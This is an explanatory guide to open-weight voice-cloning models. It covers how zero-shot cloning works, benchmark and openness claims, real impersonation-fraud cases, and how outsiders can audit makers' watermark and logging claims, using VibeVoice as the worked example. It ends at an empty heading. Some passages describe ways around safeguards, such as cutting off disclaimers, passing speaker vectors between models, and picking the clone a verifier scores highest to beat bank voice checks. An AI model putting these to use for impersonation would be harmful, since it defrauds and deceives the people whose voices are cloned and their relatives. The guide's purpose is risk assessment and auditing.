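# Voice cloning and open speech models: how to check claims about safety, transparency and provenance

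## Open voice models and the claims made for them

Voice cloning is the generation of new speech that sounds like a particular person. It is a form of text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into speech. Cloning used to require long recordings of one speaker and a separate training run for each new voice. Current systems can do zero-shot cloning, in which a user supplies a text and a few seconds of someone's speech, and the model generates the text as speech in that voice without further training. Several of these models are open-weight, meaning their makers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and anyone with a suitable computer can download and run the models.

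Most uses of voice cloning are ordinary. People losing their speech to motor neurone disease can keep speaking, through a device, in a voice rebuilt from old recordings. In *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), its announcement of a voice model, the French AI company Mistral proposes customer-support lines and spoken translation that keeps the speaker's voice. The programmer Ronacher wanted a narrator for a dungeon game he was building with his children (*Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, 2026). Voice cloning can also be used for fraud and impersonation, so makers often claim that their model's output carries a watermark (a signal that listeners do not notice but a matching program can detect), that cloning has limits, or that openness lets outsiders audit the model. Checking any of these claims takes some knowledge of how the models work and what their makers have published.

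### How zero-shot cloning works

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the recent history of speech synthesis into three periods. Systems of the early 2000s used statistical models to predict features such as pitch and duration, and their speech sounded dull. From 2016, neural networks such as WaveNet and Tacotron came close to human quality. In 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E recast text-to-speech as predicting a sequence of speech codes, much as a language model predicts the next word. That design can clone a voice with almost no extra work, because when the sequence opens with a stretch of one person's voice, the most likely continuation is more speech in the same voice.

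Voxtral TTS, which Mistral released in March 2026, is a good example because Mistral has described every stage. It has three parts and about 4 billion parameters in total. Mistral lists 3.4 billion for the main network, or "backbone", 390 million for a second network that fills in acoustic detail, and 300 million for a neural codec. The codec is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses audio into codes and a decoder that rebuilds audio from them.

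The encoder works first. As Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, describe it, the encoder takes in the reference clip at 24,000 samples a second and puts out 12.5 frames a second, each made of 37 whole numbers. One of the 37 is a "semantic" code with 8,192 possible values. Mistral trained it to line up with the internal states of Whisper, a speech recogniser, so it mostly tracks the words. The other 36 are "acoustic" codes with 21 levels each, and they carry the remaining detail of the sound. The data rate is therefore

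12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 12.5 × (13 + 158) ≈ 2,140 bits per second,

against 384,000 for uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate. Ten seconds of someone's voice shrink to 125 frames, or 4,625 small numbers.

In the prediction stage, the backbone receives the codes of the reference clip, followed by the text to speak. For each new frame, it computes an internal state and uses it to pick a semantic code. The second network supplies the 36 acoustic codes by flow matching. It starts from random noise, moves the noise in eight steps towards values that fit the backbone's state, and rounds each value to one of the 21 levels. The finished frame goes back into the backbone as input for the next one, and this repeats until the backbone produces an end marker. The decoder then turns the frames into a waveform.

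The training explains why so little input is enough. Mistral built its examples from a voice reference, a transcript, and a recording of that transcript, and scored the model only on how well it predicted the recording. This trained the model to reproduce an unfamiliar voice saying new words, and a user needs no transcript of the reference clip. Liu and colleagues give the clip's length as 3 to 30 seconds. Mistral's announcement gives 5 to 25 seconds in one place and "as little as 3s" in another. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that a maker's own documents can disagree. No step in the process depends on whose voice is used, although the version Mistral published for download lacks the encoder.

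Other models compress the reference differently. Qwen3-TTS, from Alibaba's Qwen team, can reduce a clip to a speaker vector, a single list of numbers that represents the whole voice. Ronacher made one from 28 seconds of his own conference talk and found that it held 2,048 numbers. Similar voices get similar vectors, and he could average his own with an invented speaker's to get voices in between. Anyone who has such a vector no longer needs the recording. The sample code for Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* also turns a clip of 5 to 10 seconds into a speaker vector, then generates codes and a waveform. VoxCPM2, from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, predicts continuous values instead of discrete codes, as the VoxCPM Team (2026) explains in *VoxCPM2*. The team also offers fine-tuning, which trains the model further on 5 to 10 minutes of audio from one speaker. Fine-tuning is not zero-shot cloning,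 and a limit on one does not necessarily affect the other.

### How good the open models are

New voice models come out often. Fish Audio, a voice-software company, launched Drama 3 on 13 October 2026 (Fish Audio, 2026). A week later, the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group published five speech models, according to TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ming-3.0 speech models* (2026). The San Francisco company Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini in November. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 886 million parameters, about 100 million of them active at any moment, and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

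The best human comparison with a known organiser is Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, plays visitors two samples of the same text without naming the models and asks which sounds more natural. It converts the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The leader, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS, scored 1224. The best open-weight model, Fish Audio's S2 Pro, scored 1117, and Voxtral TTS scored 1081. Only 15 of the 84 models were open-weight. The figures date from about the middle of 2026, based on a nearly identical top of the table from June in Spokes.wiki's *Artificial Analysis — Text-to-Speech Leaderboard* (2026). They are older than Drama 3, Ming-3.0 and ZONOS3-Mini, so the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model may have narrowed.

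Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 107 points means listeners would pick the leader over S2 Pro in about 65 of 100 pairings, a clear but not overwhelming preference. The vote measures how natural voices sound in American and British accents, not how closely they resemble a particular person. Artificial Analysis' *Best Controlled Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* describes a second arena that is more relevant to cloning, in which every model speaks in the same cloned voices.

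Liu and colleagues at Mistral tested cloning with two well-known voices in each of nine languages. In blind comparisons with clones made by Flash v2.5, a fast commercial model from ElevenLabs, native speakers preferred Voxtral TTS in 68.4% of cases, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The results range from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish, with only two voices behind each number. The same paper reports that another ElevenLabs model, v3, does better than Flash v2.5 with human listeners, but the published cloning results include no comparison with v3. In a separate test with preset voices, Voxtral TTS did about as well as v3, winning 51.0% or 55.4% of comparisons depending on how the testers prompted for emotion, but it lost to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, winning 35.4% and 37.1%. The 68.4% figure is probably accurate, but it supports only a claim about cloning compared with Flash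 v2.5, not a claim that Voxtral TTS is better than commercial systems in general.

Automatic scores need even more care. Speaker similarity, the usual measure of likeness, uses a separate network to turn the reference and the clone into vectors, then measures how closely their directions match. On one standard test, Voxtral TTS scored 0.628, against 0.413 for Flash v2.5 and 0.392 for v3. Yang and colleagues warn that background noise and the recording channel can shift such scores, and that above a certain level, further gains make little difference to a listener. Results also depend on which network is used. When Ronacher used Qwen's speaker vectors to find his own voice in a podcast, with the conference clip as reference, the method failed completely. ECAPA, a network built for speaker verification, was right in 97% of the two-second windows.

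Intelligibility scores have the same weakness, since they come from running a speech recogniser on the output and counting its mistakes. For Arabic, the VoxCPM Team list a word error rate of 13.0% on one public test and a character error rate of 1.2% on their own. The texts, the recogniser and the unit of counting differ between the tests, and a reader who saw only the first figure would form quite a different view of the model from one who saw only the second.

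A clone that loses to the best commercial system in a quiet side-by-side test may still convince a relative over the phone, as Ronacher remarked after hearing a clone made from an imperfect conference recording. Such tests don't measure how good a clone must be to deceive someone.

### What "open" can refer to

Makers and journalists use "open" and "open source" for at least four things, and a release can include some without the others.

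Open weights let a user run the model offline as often as they like, test its output, and fine-tune or otherwise change it, but they do not show which recordings were used to train it. Open inference code, which runs the finished model, lets a reader see what happens before and after the model runs, for instance whether a separate step adds a watermark at the end. Open training code lets a group with enough computing power repeat the training or vary it. Clark and colleagues released the weights and both kinds of code for ZONOS3-Mini.

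Someone would need open training data to find out whether a model includes a particular person's voice, and on what terms. Developers tend to report only how much data they used. The VoxCPM Team cite more than 2 million hours of speech, and the Qwen3-TTS report, quoted in Willison's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, cites more than 5 million, or about 570 years of continuous audio. These figures don't describe what the collections contain. Some speech collections are public, such as the two used in the experiments in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026): LibriSpeech and YODAS, a set of YouTube recordings under a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse with credit. But the licence covers copyright in the recordings and is not evidence that everyone heard in them agreed to have their voice cloned.

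An open licence sets out what people may do with a model. Anyone can download Voxtral TTS, but its licence rules out commercial use. Apache-2.0, a standard software licence, allows commercial use and modification and has no clause about impersonation. Commercial use of Drama 3 is free only for companies with total revenue under $500,000 a year, and running the model as a hosted voice service requires a separate licence (Bartlett, 2026, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*).

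| Model | Maker | Released | Parameters | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba (Qwen) | January 2026 | 0.6 or 1.7 billion | Apache-2.0 |
| Voxtral TTS | Mistral | March 2026 | 4 billion | Creative Commons, non-commercial |
| VoxCPM2 | OpenBMB | April 2026 | 2 billion | Apache-2.0 |
| Drama 3 | Fish Audio | October 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion active) | Free commercial use below a revenue cap |
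| ZONOS3-Mini | Zyphra | November 2026 | 886 million (100 million active) | Apache-2.0 |

A model is not necessarily open just because others with the same family name are. Mistral launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026, and Mistral's *Voxtral 3* offers it through the company's own servers or for "self-deployment" on a customer's machines. Bartlett found nothing to download, and Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French review that went through the licences, reached the same result. Self-deployment presumably means an arrangement with Mistral.

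### Local copies and hosted services

A hosted service runs on the provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The provider receives the reference clip, the text and the customer's account details. It can ask for proof of consent, refuse to clone a politician's voice, add a watermark to every file before sending it, keep logs for investigators and close accounts.

The maker can do none of these things when the model runs locally. The clip, the text and the output stay on the user's machine, and the maker does not learn that a clone exists. The hardware requirements are modest. VoxCPM2 needs about 8 GB of graphics memory, and Bartlett mentions a volunteer's conversion of the smaller Qwen3-TTS model that takes about 1.9 GB, including the codec, and runs without a graphics card. The maker also cannot recall the weights. Mistral could keep Voxtral 3 on its servers, but copies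 of the March model would remain on other people's disks.

Users can also modify a model they run locally. Qwen published one model that clones voices and another, with nine built-in speakers, that follows instructions such as "whisper". Its documentation gave no way to do both at once. Ronacher noticed that the two models had nearly identical weights, and used a short piece of code to take a speaker vector from the first and pass it to the second. He wanted a better narrator, but the same method would defeat a safeguard that depends on how the maker split features between models. Volunteers have also rewritten VoxCPM in other programming languages and for other chips, and the VoxCPM Team point out that OpenBMB does not maintain those versions. Any watermarking step in the original program would be missing from a rewrite unless the volunteer copied it.

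A third party that downloads an open model and sells access to it falls between the two. That company can see what its customers do and stop them, but the model's maker still cannot. So anyone giving an assurance about a voice model has to specify which arrangement it covers. For example, a company's claim that "all our output is watermarked" may be true of audio generated on its website but false of audio generated with the weights it published.

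The maker's loss of control over an open model is also much of the case for releasing it. A patient's recordings need not leave the house, and a voice that someone depends on does not vanish when a company changes its prices or closes. Researchers can generate as many samples as they need to test watermarks and detectors without depending on a provider's permission. Hosting in a friendly jurisdiction is not a full substitute for running a model locally. Le Recul notes that Voxtral 3's European servers do not by themselves settle whether Mistral keeps the conversations. But publication is irreversible. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* names impersonation and fraud as risks and was released without voice models. How much another release adds to the danger depends on how much is already in circulation, which was a good deal by late 2026.

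### What makers claim

The assurances fall into four kinds, and each calls for its own evidence.

Some developers claim that their model's speech carries a mark identifying it as synthetic. The evidence for this is the audio and a program that finds the mark in it. The VoxCPM Team "strongly recommend" that users label AI-generated content, which is advice to users and not a claim that the model marks its output.

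Other claims are about access. The maker says that only certain people can clone voices, that only certain voices can be cloned, or that cloning requires consent. A tester can check this by trying to clone a voice that the limit should exclude. A written prohibition is weaker than a limit in the software. The VoxCPM Team declare impersonation and fraud "strictly forbidden" in a document that also gives the command for cloning any voice from a file.

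Claims about how a voice model was made cover where the training speech came from and whether the speakers agreed. Confirming them requires records, such as a list of sources with licences or signed consent forms, and someone able to inspect those records, because listening to the model's output cannot confirm them.

The last kind of claim makers make is that outsiders can audit a model because it is open. Whether they can depends on which parts are open and what they want to know. Weights and inference code are enough to test whether a watermark is present, but they are of little help in checking claims about consent. Auditability (how far someone other than the maker can test a claim with the material available) therefore varies from claim to claim, even within one release. A claim that can be audited also remains untested until someone does the audit. Yang and colleagues observe that the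 field's standard evaluations largely leave out identity spoofing and disinformation, which developers typically cover in an ethics statement or a brief disclaimer.

### Error rates

Many of the checks end with a program that classifies a recording as marked or unmarked, or as synthetic or genuine. These programs make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of genuine or unmarked recordings that the program wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of synthetic or marked recordings that it misses.

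A detector classifies speech as genuine or synthetic from the sound alone. Suppose a detector gives 200 genuine recordings and 100 clones suspicion scores from 0 to 100. If the tester flags everything above 50, the detector wrongly flags 4 genuine recordings (a false positive rate of 2%) and misses 15 clones (a false negative rate of 15%). If the tester lowers the threshold to 35, the detector wrongly flags 12 genuine recordings and misses 6 clones, so both rates are 6%. The rate at which the two are equal, here 6%, is the equal error rate (EER).

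Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a detector in one number that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. But somebody has to choose a threshold to use the detector. A bank may want the threshold of 50 because every false alarm would annoy an honest caller, while an investigator who can listen again to each flagged file may prefer one below 35. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, barely differs between the two, at 93.7% for the first threshold and 94.0% for the second, although the number of missed clones falls from 15 to 6. A maker who reports that a program finds 99% of watermarked clips has given a false negative rate of 1% but no false positive rate, which is also needed because a program that flagged every recording would find 100% of them.

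## What misuse a safety claim has to answer

Error rates matter only if someone can run the detection program. A parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone has a few minutes to decide and usually no recording to test. A newspaper can spend a day on a suspicious clip, and a bank can check every call automatically. A watermark or detector may help against one misuse and do nothing about another, so a maker who calls a model "safe" has to specify which misuse its safeguards address.

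### Six misuses and what they require

In family fraud, a caller poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money. The attacker needs a phone number, a story and a few seconds of the relative's speech, which a social media video can supply. The clone only has to cry for help in a recorded sentence or two before an accomplice takes over as a lawyer or a kidnapper. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, described such a call to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. She heard what she took for her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and a man demanded $1 million, then $50,000. She learned that her daughter was safe before she paid anything. The main evidence that the voice was cloned is DeStefano's certainty that it was her daughter's, but a good mimic might also have convinced a frightened parent. A live call helps the attacker either way. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites research showing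 that people comply more often in real-time conversation and, under time pressure, rely on rules of thumb instead of checking.

Fraud against a company takes more preparation. An executive's voice is easy to find in conference talks and earnings calls, but the attacker also has to know who can approve a payment, and that employee may ask questions. To answer them live, the attacker can type replies into a fast text-to-speech model or use voice conversion. Voice conversion turns one person's speech into another person's voice while keeping the words and timing. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) argues that conversion suits live calls better because it preserves the speaker's intonation, and puts the delay of current systems at under 100 milliseconds. A safeguard in a text-to-speech model has no effect on an attacker who uses voice conversion.

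The best-known case involving a company cost the engineering firm Arup about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. Arup confirmed that the voices and images were fake. *Expose Your Disguise* attributes the deception to real-time voice conversion, but Hong Kong police said at the time that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance and added fake voices. Nobody has publicly identified the software.

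Senior officials have hours of clean speech online, and a recorded message can be enough to start an exchange. In June 2025, someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The State Department warned its diplomats that the voice was AI-generated, and an official described the attempt as unsuccessful. The public evidence that the voice was synthetic is the department's statement. Unlike a parent on a live call, the recipients could keep the messages and phone Rubio's office to check.

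Election deception draws on the same public recordings but targets many people at once. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, describe a January 2024 case in which tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a 40-second automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. Paul Carpenter, a magician, received $150 for making the audio with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning from $5 a month. The evidence is unusually good because Carpenter publicly explained how he made the audio. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the phone company that carried the calls $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in June 2025.

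False news reports are another form of political deception. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can clone a newsreader's voice from published clips and lay it over stock footage, so that viewers can't see the speaker's lips. Newsreaders from the German programme Tagesschau were targeted in 2023, in clips that made false claims about the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic.

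Harassers can use recorded voice clones as well as live ones, and they can target people whom a block on cloning politicians and celebrities would not protect. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received many threats. A forensic analyst working with the FBI found traces of AI-generated speech with later human editing, and police traced the clip to the school's athletic director, who was sentenced to four months in jail in 2025.

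In voice authentication, a program checks the caller's voice instead of a person. A bank stores a speaker vector for each customer and accepts a caller whose vector is similar enough. The attacker needs a sample of the customer's speech, a phone line and whatever else the bank asks for, such as a date of birth. The attacker can often play recorded phrases. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox tested this on his own Lloyds Bank account and got in with a clone he had made on ElevenLabs, so the voice was certainly synthetic.

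*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a more systematic test of a leading speaker verification model, using clones from three systems. The model accepted the wrong person's genuine voice only 0.01% of the time, but that rate describes people who were not trying to sound like the target. It accepted clones from all three systems at high rates. The clones' average similarity to the target was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two real recordings of one speaker. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which zero-shot clones passed commercial verification systems. Because the similarity scores in model papers come from the same kind of network as the one tested here, a high score in a maker's documentation is some evidence that the model's clones would pass a bank's check.

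### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints with some reference to AI in 2025, about 2% of the total, according to the artificial intelligence section of its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These complainants lost $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses ($ million) | AI-related losses ($ million) |
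|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 8,648.6 | 632.0 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 3,046.6 | 30.3 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 929.3 | 19.0 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 797.9 | 7.1 |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 27.7 | 1.4 |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 20,877 | 893.3 |

Not all AI-related complaints involve a cloned voice. Some involve emails or dating profiles written by chatbots, or generated video. Investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, includes fake endorsements in the voices of celebrities and chief executives, but also chatbots that carry on thousands of text conversations at once. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers to redirect payments, mostly by email and occasionally with a cloned voice as well.

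The FBI's closest figure for losses to cloned voices is a little over $5 million, lost to "distress" scams in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Few victims could tell a clone from a human mimic, so the figure covers suspected clones. It may also be too low. The FBI compares the $632 million in investment fraud losses linked to AI with more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

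The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, counts imposter scams regardless of how the scammer impersonated someone. The FTC (2026) put losses to these scams in 2025 at $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. People posing as government agencies took about $920 million, and those posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion. The scams reached people by text, email, social media and search results as well as by phone. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. Victims can complain to both agencies, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

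Figures from elsewhere have the same limitation. Singapore's police recorded 1,504 cases of fraudsters posing as government officials in 2024, with losses of S$151.3 million, but they classify these cases by whom the caller claimed to be, not by how the caller produced the voice. These statistics show that impersonation fraud is a large and growing problem. Anyone who quotes the $3.5 billion as the cost of voice cloning misuses the number, as does a maker who quotes the $5 million as the upper limit of that cost.

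### Whether listeners can tell

A voice clone can fail to fool a listener because it doesn't sound like the right person or because it sounds like a machine. Barrington and colleagues tested both. They used ElevenLabs to clone 220 American speakers from recordings of just two prompts each. In one experiment, 304 listeners judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs with two real recordings of one speaker, 83% of pairs with a real recording and a clone, and 11% of pairs with two different people chosen for their similar voices.

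In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them clones, and labeled each as real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a long conversation may give a listener a better chance than these figures suggest.

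Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger identity test, in which 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures with each other and with clones from a commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. Listeners judged a clone and its real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses, a much higher rate than Barrington and colleagues found. They also judged two real recordings of one speaker to be different people in 31% of such pairs. Voices vary between interviews, and most listeners did not recognise the speakers. Relative to real recordings, the two studies nearly agree. A clone passed as its speaker about 83% as often as a genuine recording did in Barrington and colleagues' study, and about 86% as often in *VIPBench*.

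On the question of real or artificial, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found listeners close to helpless. They cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech each, and 50 listeners judged the clones and the originals. The listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real voices. A standard measure of how well people separate two categories is

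d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people cannot separate the categories at all. Here it is z(0.62) − z(0.58) ≈ 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A repeat with 50 new listeners gave 70% and 72%, and a d′ of 0.13. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones, which took away some of the cues that listeners in other studies report using.

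Both of these studies used a commercial service, but Gohsen and colleagues used TorToise, an open-source system, to clone four well-known British and American newsreaders. Their 30 listeners heard a sample of each real voice, then correctly identified 63% of the clones and 70% of the genuine clips. Accuracy did not differ significantly when listeners also had to watch for a sequence of digits on a screen. When the voices accompanied news footage, overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, for reasons that remain unclear.

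The evidence is thinnest on familiar voices, which matter most in family fraud. Gohsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Barnekow and others in which participants heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and correctly identified the clone in only 37% of cases. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), by contrast, people who knew the speaker often acknowledged the likeness but also noticed differences from the real voice. They were watching an animated character with a stiff face, which probably made them more critical than someone answering a phone would be.

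Training has not yet solved the problem of telling cloned voices from real ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, from March 2026, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make their judgments more accurate. Listeners in these tests also mistook roughly three in ten genuine voices or more for fakes, so a suspicious listener may dismiss a real relative in trouble. A maker cannot reasonably count the victim's ability to recognize a fake as a safeguard. Hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number works however good the clone is.

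### What open models add

The added risk of an open model is the difference between what criminals can do with it and what they could do anyway, with a hosted service or with no cloning at all.

There are good reasons to think the difference is small. Carpenter, a magician, and Cox, a journalist, both used a hosted service cheaply and without much trouble. The best hosted voices also still beat the best open ones in listening tests. Most impersonation does not seem to need a clone. AI-related complaints account for less than 1% of the losses from government impersonation reported to the FBI. Even if the true share were ten times as high, over 90% of the losses would not have involved AI.

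With an open model, no provider can refuse the job or charge per call. A criminal could generate hundreds of versions of a sentence, run them through a downloaded verification model and play the bank only the one with the highest score. This doesn't take much skill or equipment. Gohsen and colleagues tried several open-source systems and note that TorToise has a graphical interface that an attacker can use without expertise. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* reports that training the models for its attacks took under two hours on one consumer graphics card. But Gohsen and colleagues collected at least an hour of clean speech for each newsreader and edited the output by hand. Their result shows what open tools can do to a public figure, and is weaker evidence about a private person with a few seconds of speech online.

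Much of the disagreement depends on how strict the hosted services are. If they let anyone with $5 clone any voice, an open model mainly adds anonymity, which a criminal with a stolen credit card may already have. If they check consent and refuse to clone politicians, criminals have a reason to switch to an open model that does neither. Better safeguards on hosted services therefore increase the added risk of open models, at least for the misuses those safeguards stop.

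Case records cannot settle the question because investigators rarely trace a clone to a named model. Of the six main cases above, only the Biden call and Cox's bank test have a publicly identified cloning tool, and in both the person who made the clone disclosed it. The FBI's report breaks down losses by crime, age, state and payment method, but not by model. Hosted services keep account and billing records that make their users easier to trace, so these services would dominate the traced cases even if most criminals used open models. Developers sometimes learn of misuse themselves. Microsoft withdrew the code for its open model VibeVoice in 2025 after learning of misuse, but it described no incidents in its announcement.

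A maker's statement that nobody has linked its model to a fraud is weak evidence of safety, since the same is true of almost every voice model. Critics who blame open models for the rise in fraud losses have no better data. A more informative check is to compare the new model with those that anyone can already download, including how much reference speech it needs, whether it is fast enough for live conversation, what hardware it runs on, and how often listeners and verification systems accept its clones. A release that only matches Qwen3-TTS or VoxCPM2 on these points gives fraudsters little new capability, but one that produces the first convincing clones in a language would expose people whom earlier clones were too poor to fool.

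## Checking what a release lets outsiders inspect

Anyone with the weights, some recordings and a few listeners can compare a new voice model with its predecessors. But many of the makers' claims about safeguards and training data depend on evidence that they may never have published. An outsider can go through the documentation claim by claim to see which ones can be checked, and this first pass takes little technical skill.

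The checker first rewrites each claim so that a single observation could refute it. "Our output is watermarked" might become two claims, "every file that the downloadable model generates contains a watermark" and "a stranger can detect that watermark". Both cover the downloaded weights, not only the maker's website. The checker then writes down what would confirm or refute each claim, finds out whether the material needed to check it is public, and grades the claim. A claim is *tested* if someone other than the maker has run the check and published the result. It is *testable but untested* if the material is public but nobody has published such a check, and *untestable from outside* if only the maker has the material. The naturalness of Voxtral TTS counts as tested because Artificial Analysis had listeners compare it with other models.

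The grade describes the evidence about a claim, not whether the claim is true. A claim can be graded as tested even if it failed the test, and an untestable claim may still be true. Grades can change; for example, a watermark becomes testable once its maker publishes a detector.

Claims about "every file" are easy to refute and hard to confirm. One unmarked file is enough to refute them. If a tester generates n files and finds the mark in all of them, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

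(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred marked files suggest that the model omits the mark at most about 1% of the time. This estimate applies only to the kinds of text and settings the tester tried.

### The safeguards on VibeVoice's model card

VibeVoice, which Microsoft released in August 2025, can generate 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Its model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and safeguards, said that to guard against misuse, Microsoft had embedded an audible disclaimer (such as "This segment was generated by AI") in every synthesized file, added an imperceptible watermark "so third parties can verify VibeVoice provenance", and logged requests to generate speech. The wording remains in copies of the card that other people uploaded with the weights, including Jinstudio's *VibeVoice* and a *VibeVoice* card for a larger version of the model. These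 copies may be older than Microsoft's current card, because the file history of its *VibeVoice-1.5B* repository shows an edit to the card about five months after the weights were uploaded.

The disclaimer is the easiest of the three to check, because a listener can hear it. In a downloaded copy, it could come from a program that adds a spoken sentence to the finished audio, or from the model itself, if Microsoft had trained it to say one. A later version of VibeVoice, adapted to the popular Transformers software library, comes with example code that loads the weights, takes a reference clip and a sentence, and saves the result, with no visible step for adding a disclaimer. One variant saves the audio with a general-purpose library that only writes sound to disk, so any disclaimer would have to come from the weights or the code that runs them. Anyone who ran the example could tell within minutes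 whether the disclaimer was there, but nobody seems to have published the result. Even a working disclaimer would mostly help honest users, since a fraudster can cut it off with any audio editor.

The watermark claim is harder to check. Microsoft promised that third parties could verify the watermark, but the card gives them an email address for this, and the repository contains only weights, configuration files, figures and the card, with no detector. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, mentions neither a watermark nor a detector. The Transformers version includes the same promise but no email address. A newspaper with a suspicious clip could ask Microsoft, but it would have to trust the answer without knowing the detector's false positive rate. A statistical test can sometimes reveal a watermark without the maker's detector, but it would not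 give the newspaper the simple verification that the card describes.

Whether the released code added a watermark is a separate question that outsiders can investigate. Microsoft has withdrawn the text-to-speech code from GitHub, but the licence allowed others to keep copies. One copy is part of *VibeVoice ComfyUI*, Fabio Sarracino's add-on for a graphical program that runs generative models. Sarracino writes that he changed only the lines that give the locations of other files in the code. The add-on requires 18 software packages, none of them a dedicated watermarking library. This is only weak evidence that the code adds no watermark, because Microsoft could have written the watermarking step itself. A programmer could probably find out in an afternoon by reading the generation code, but no published source reports such a check for either the watermark or the disclaimer. Even if the code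 contains no such step, the weights could produce a watermark by themselves, and checking for that would again require a detector.

According to the model card, Microsoft logged requests in hashed form, with each one reduced to a short fingerprint from which the original is hard to recover. This claim makes sense for a service that Microsoft ran itself, such as the model's online demo, which the GitHub page lists as disabled. It cannot hold in the same way for a local copy. The published weights are in safetensors, a format that stores numbers and labels but no programs, so they cannot record a request or send it anywhere. The accompanying code could, but only over a network connection, and a user can disconnect the computer from the network and see that the model still works. Microsoft also promised to publish aggregated statistics every quarter, but none of the six entries in the GitHub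 page's news list between August 2025 and March 2026 is a statistical report.

Microsoft's card for VibeVoice-Realtime, a later *VibeVoice* model, still mentions the disclaimer and the watermark but omits the logging claim. Microsoft may have noticed that that claim did not fit a downloadable model.

| Claim about VibeVoice | Evidence that would settle it | Is the evidence public? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
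| Every file from a local copy has an audible disclaimer | Listening to generated files | Yes | Testable but untested |
| The released code adds a watermark | Reading the generation code | Yes, in third-party copies | Testable but untested |
| Third parties can verify the watermark | A detector with known error rates | No, only an email address | Untestable from outside |
| Microsoft logs requests made to local copies | Running the model without a network connection | Yes | Testable but untested, and very unlikely |
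| Microsoft logged requests to its own demo | The logs, or statistics drawn from them | No logs, and no statistics in the project's news | Untestable from outside |

The claims spread anyway. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* reported as fact that each audio file includes both marks. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* attributed the safeguards to Microsoft in the article but stated them as fact in its summary. *vibevoice-models*, another re-upload, claims that the safeguards, including request logging, are "baked into the released weights". A watermark can be built into the weights, as can a disclaimer with some effort, but request logging cannot. All these pages rely on one list that Microsoft wrote, so they count as one source and don't independently confirm the safeguards.

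### HeartMuLa's watermark

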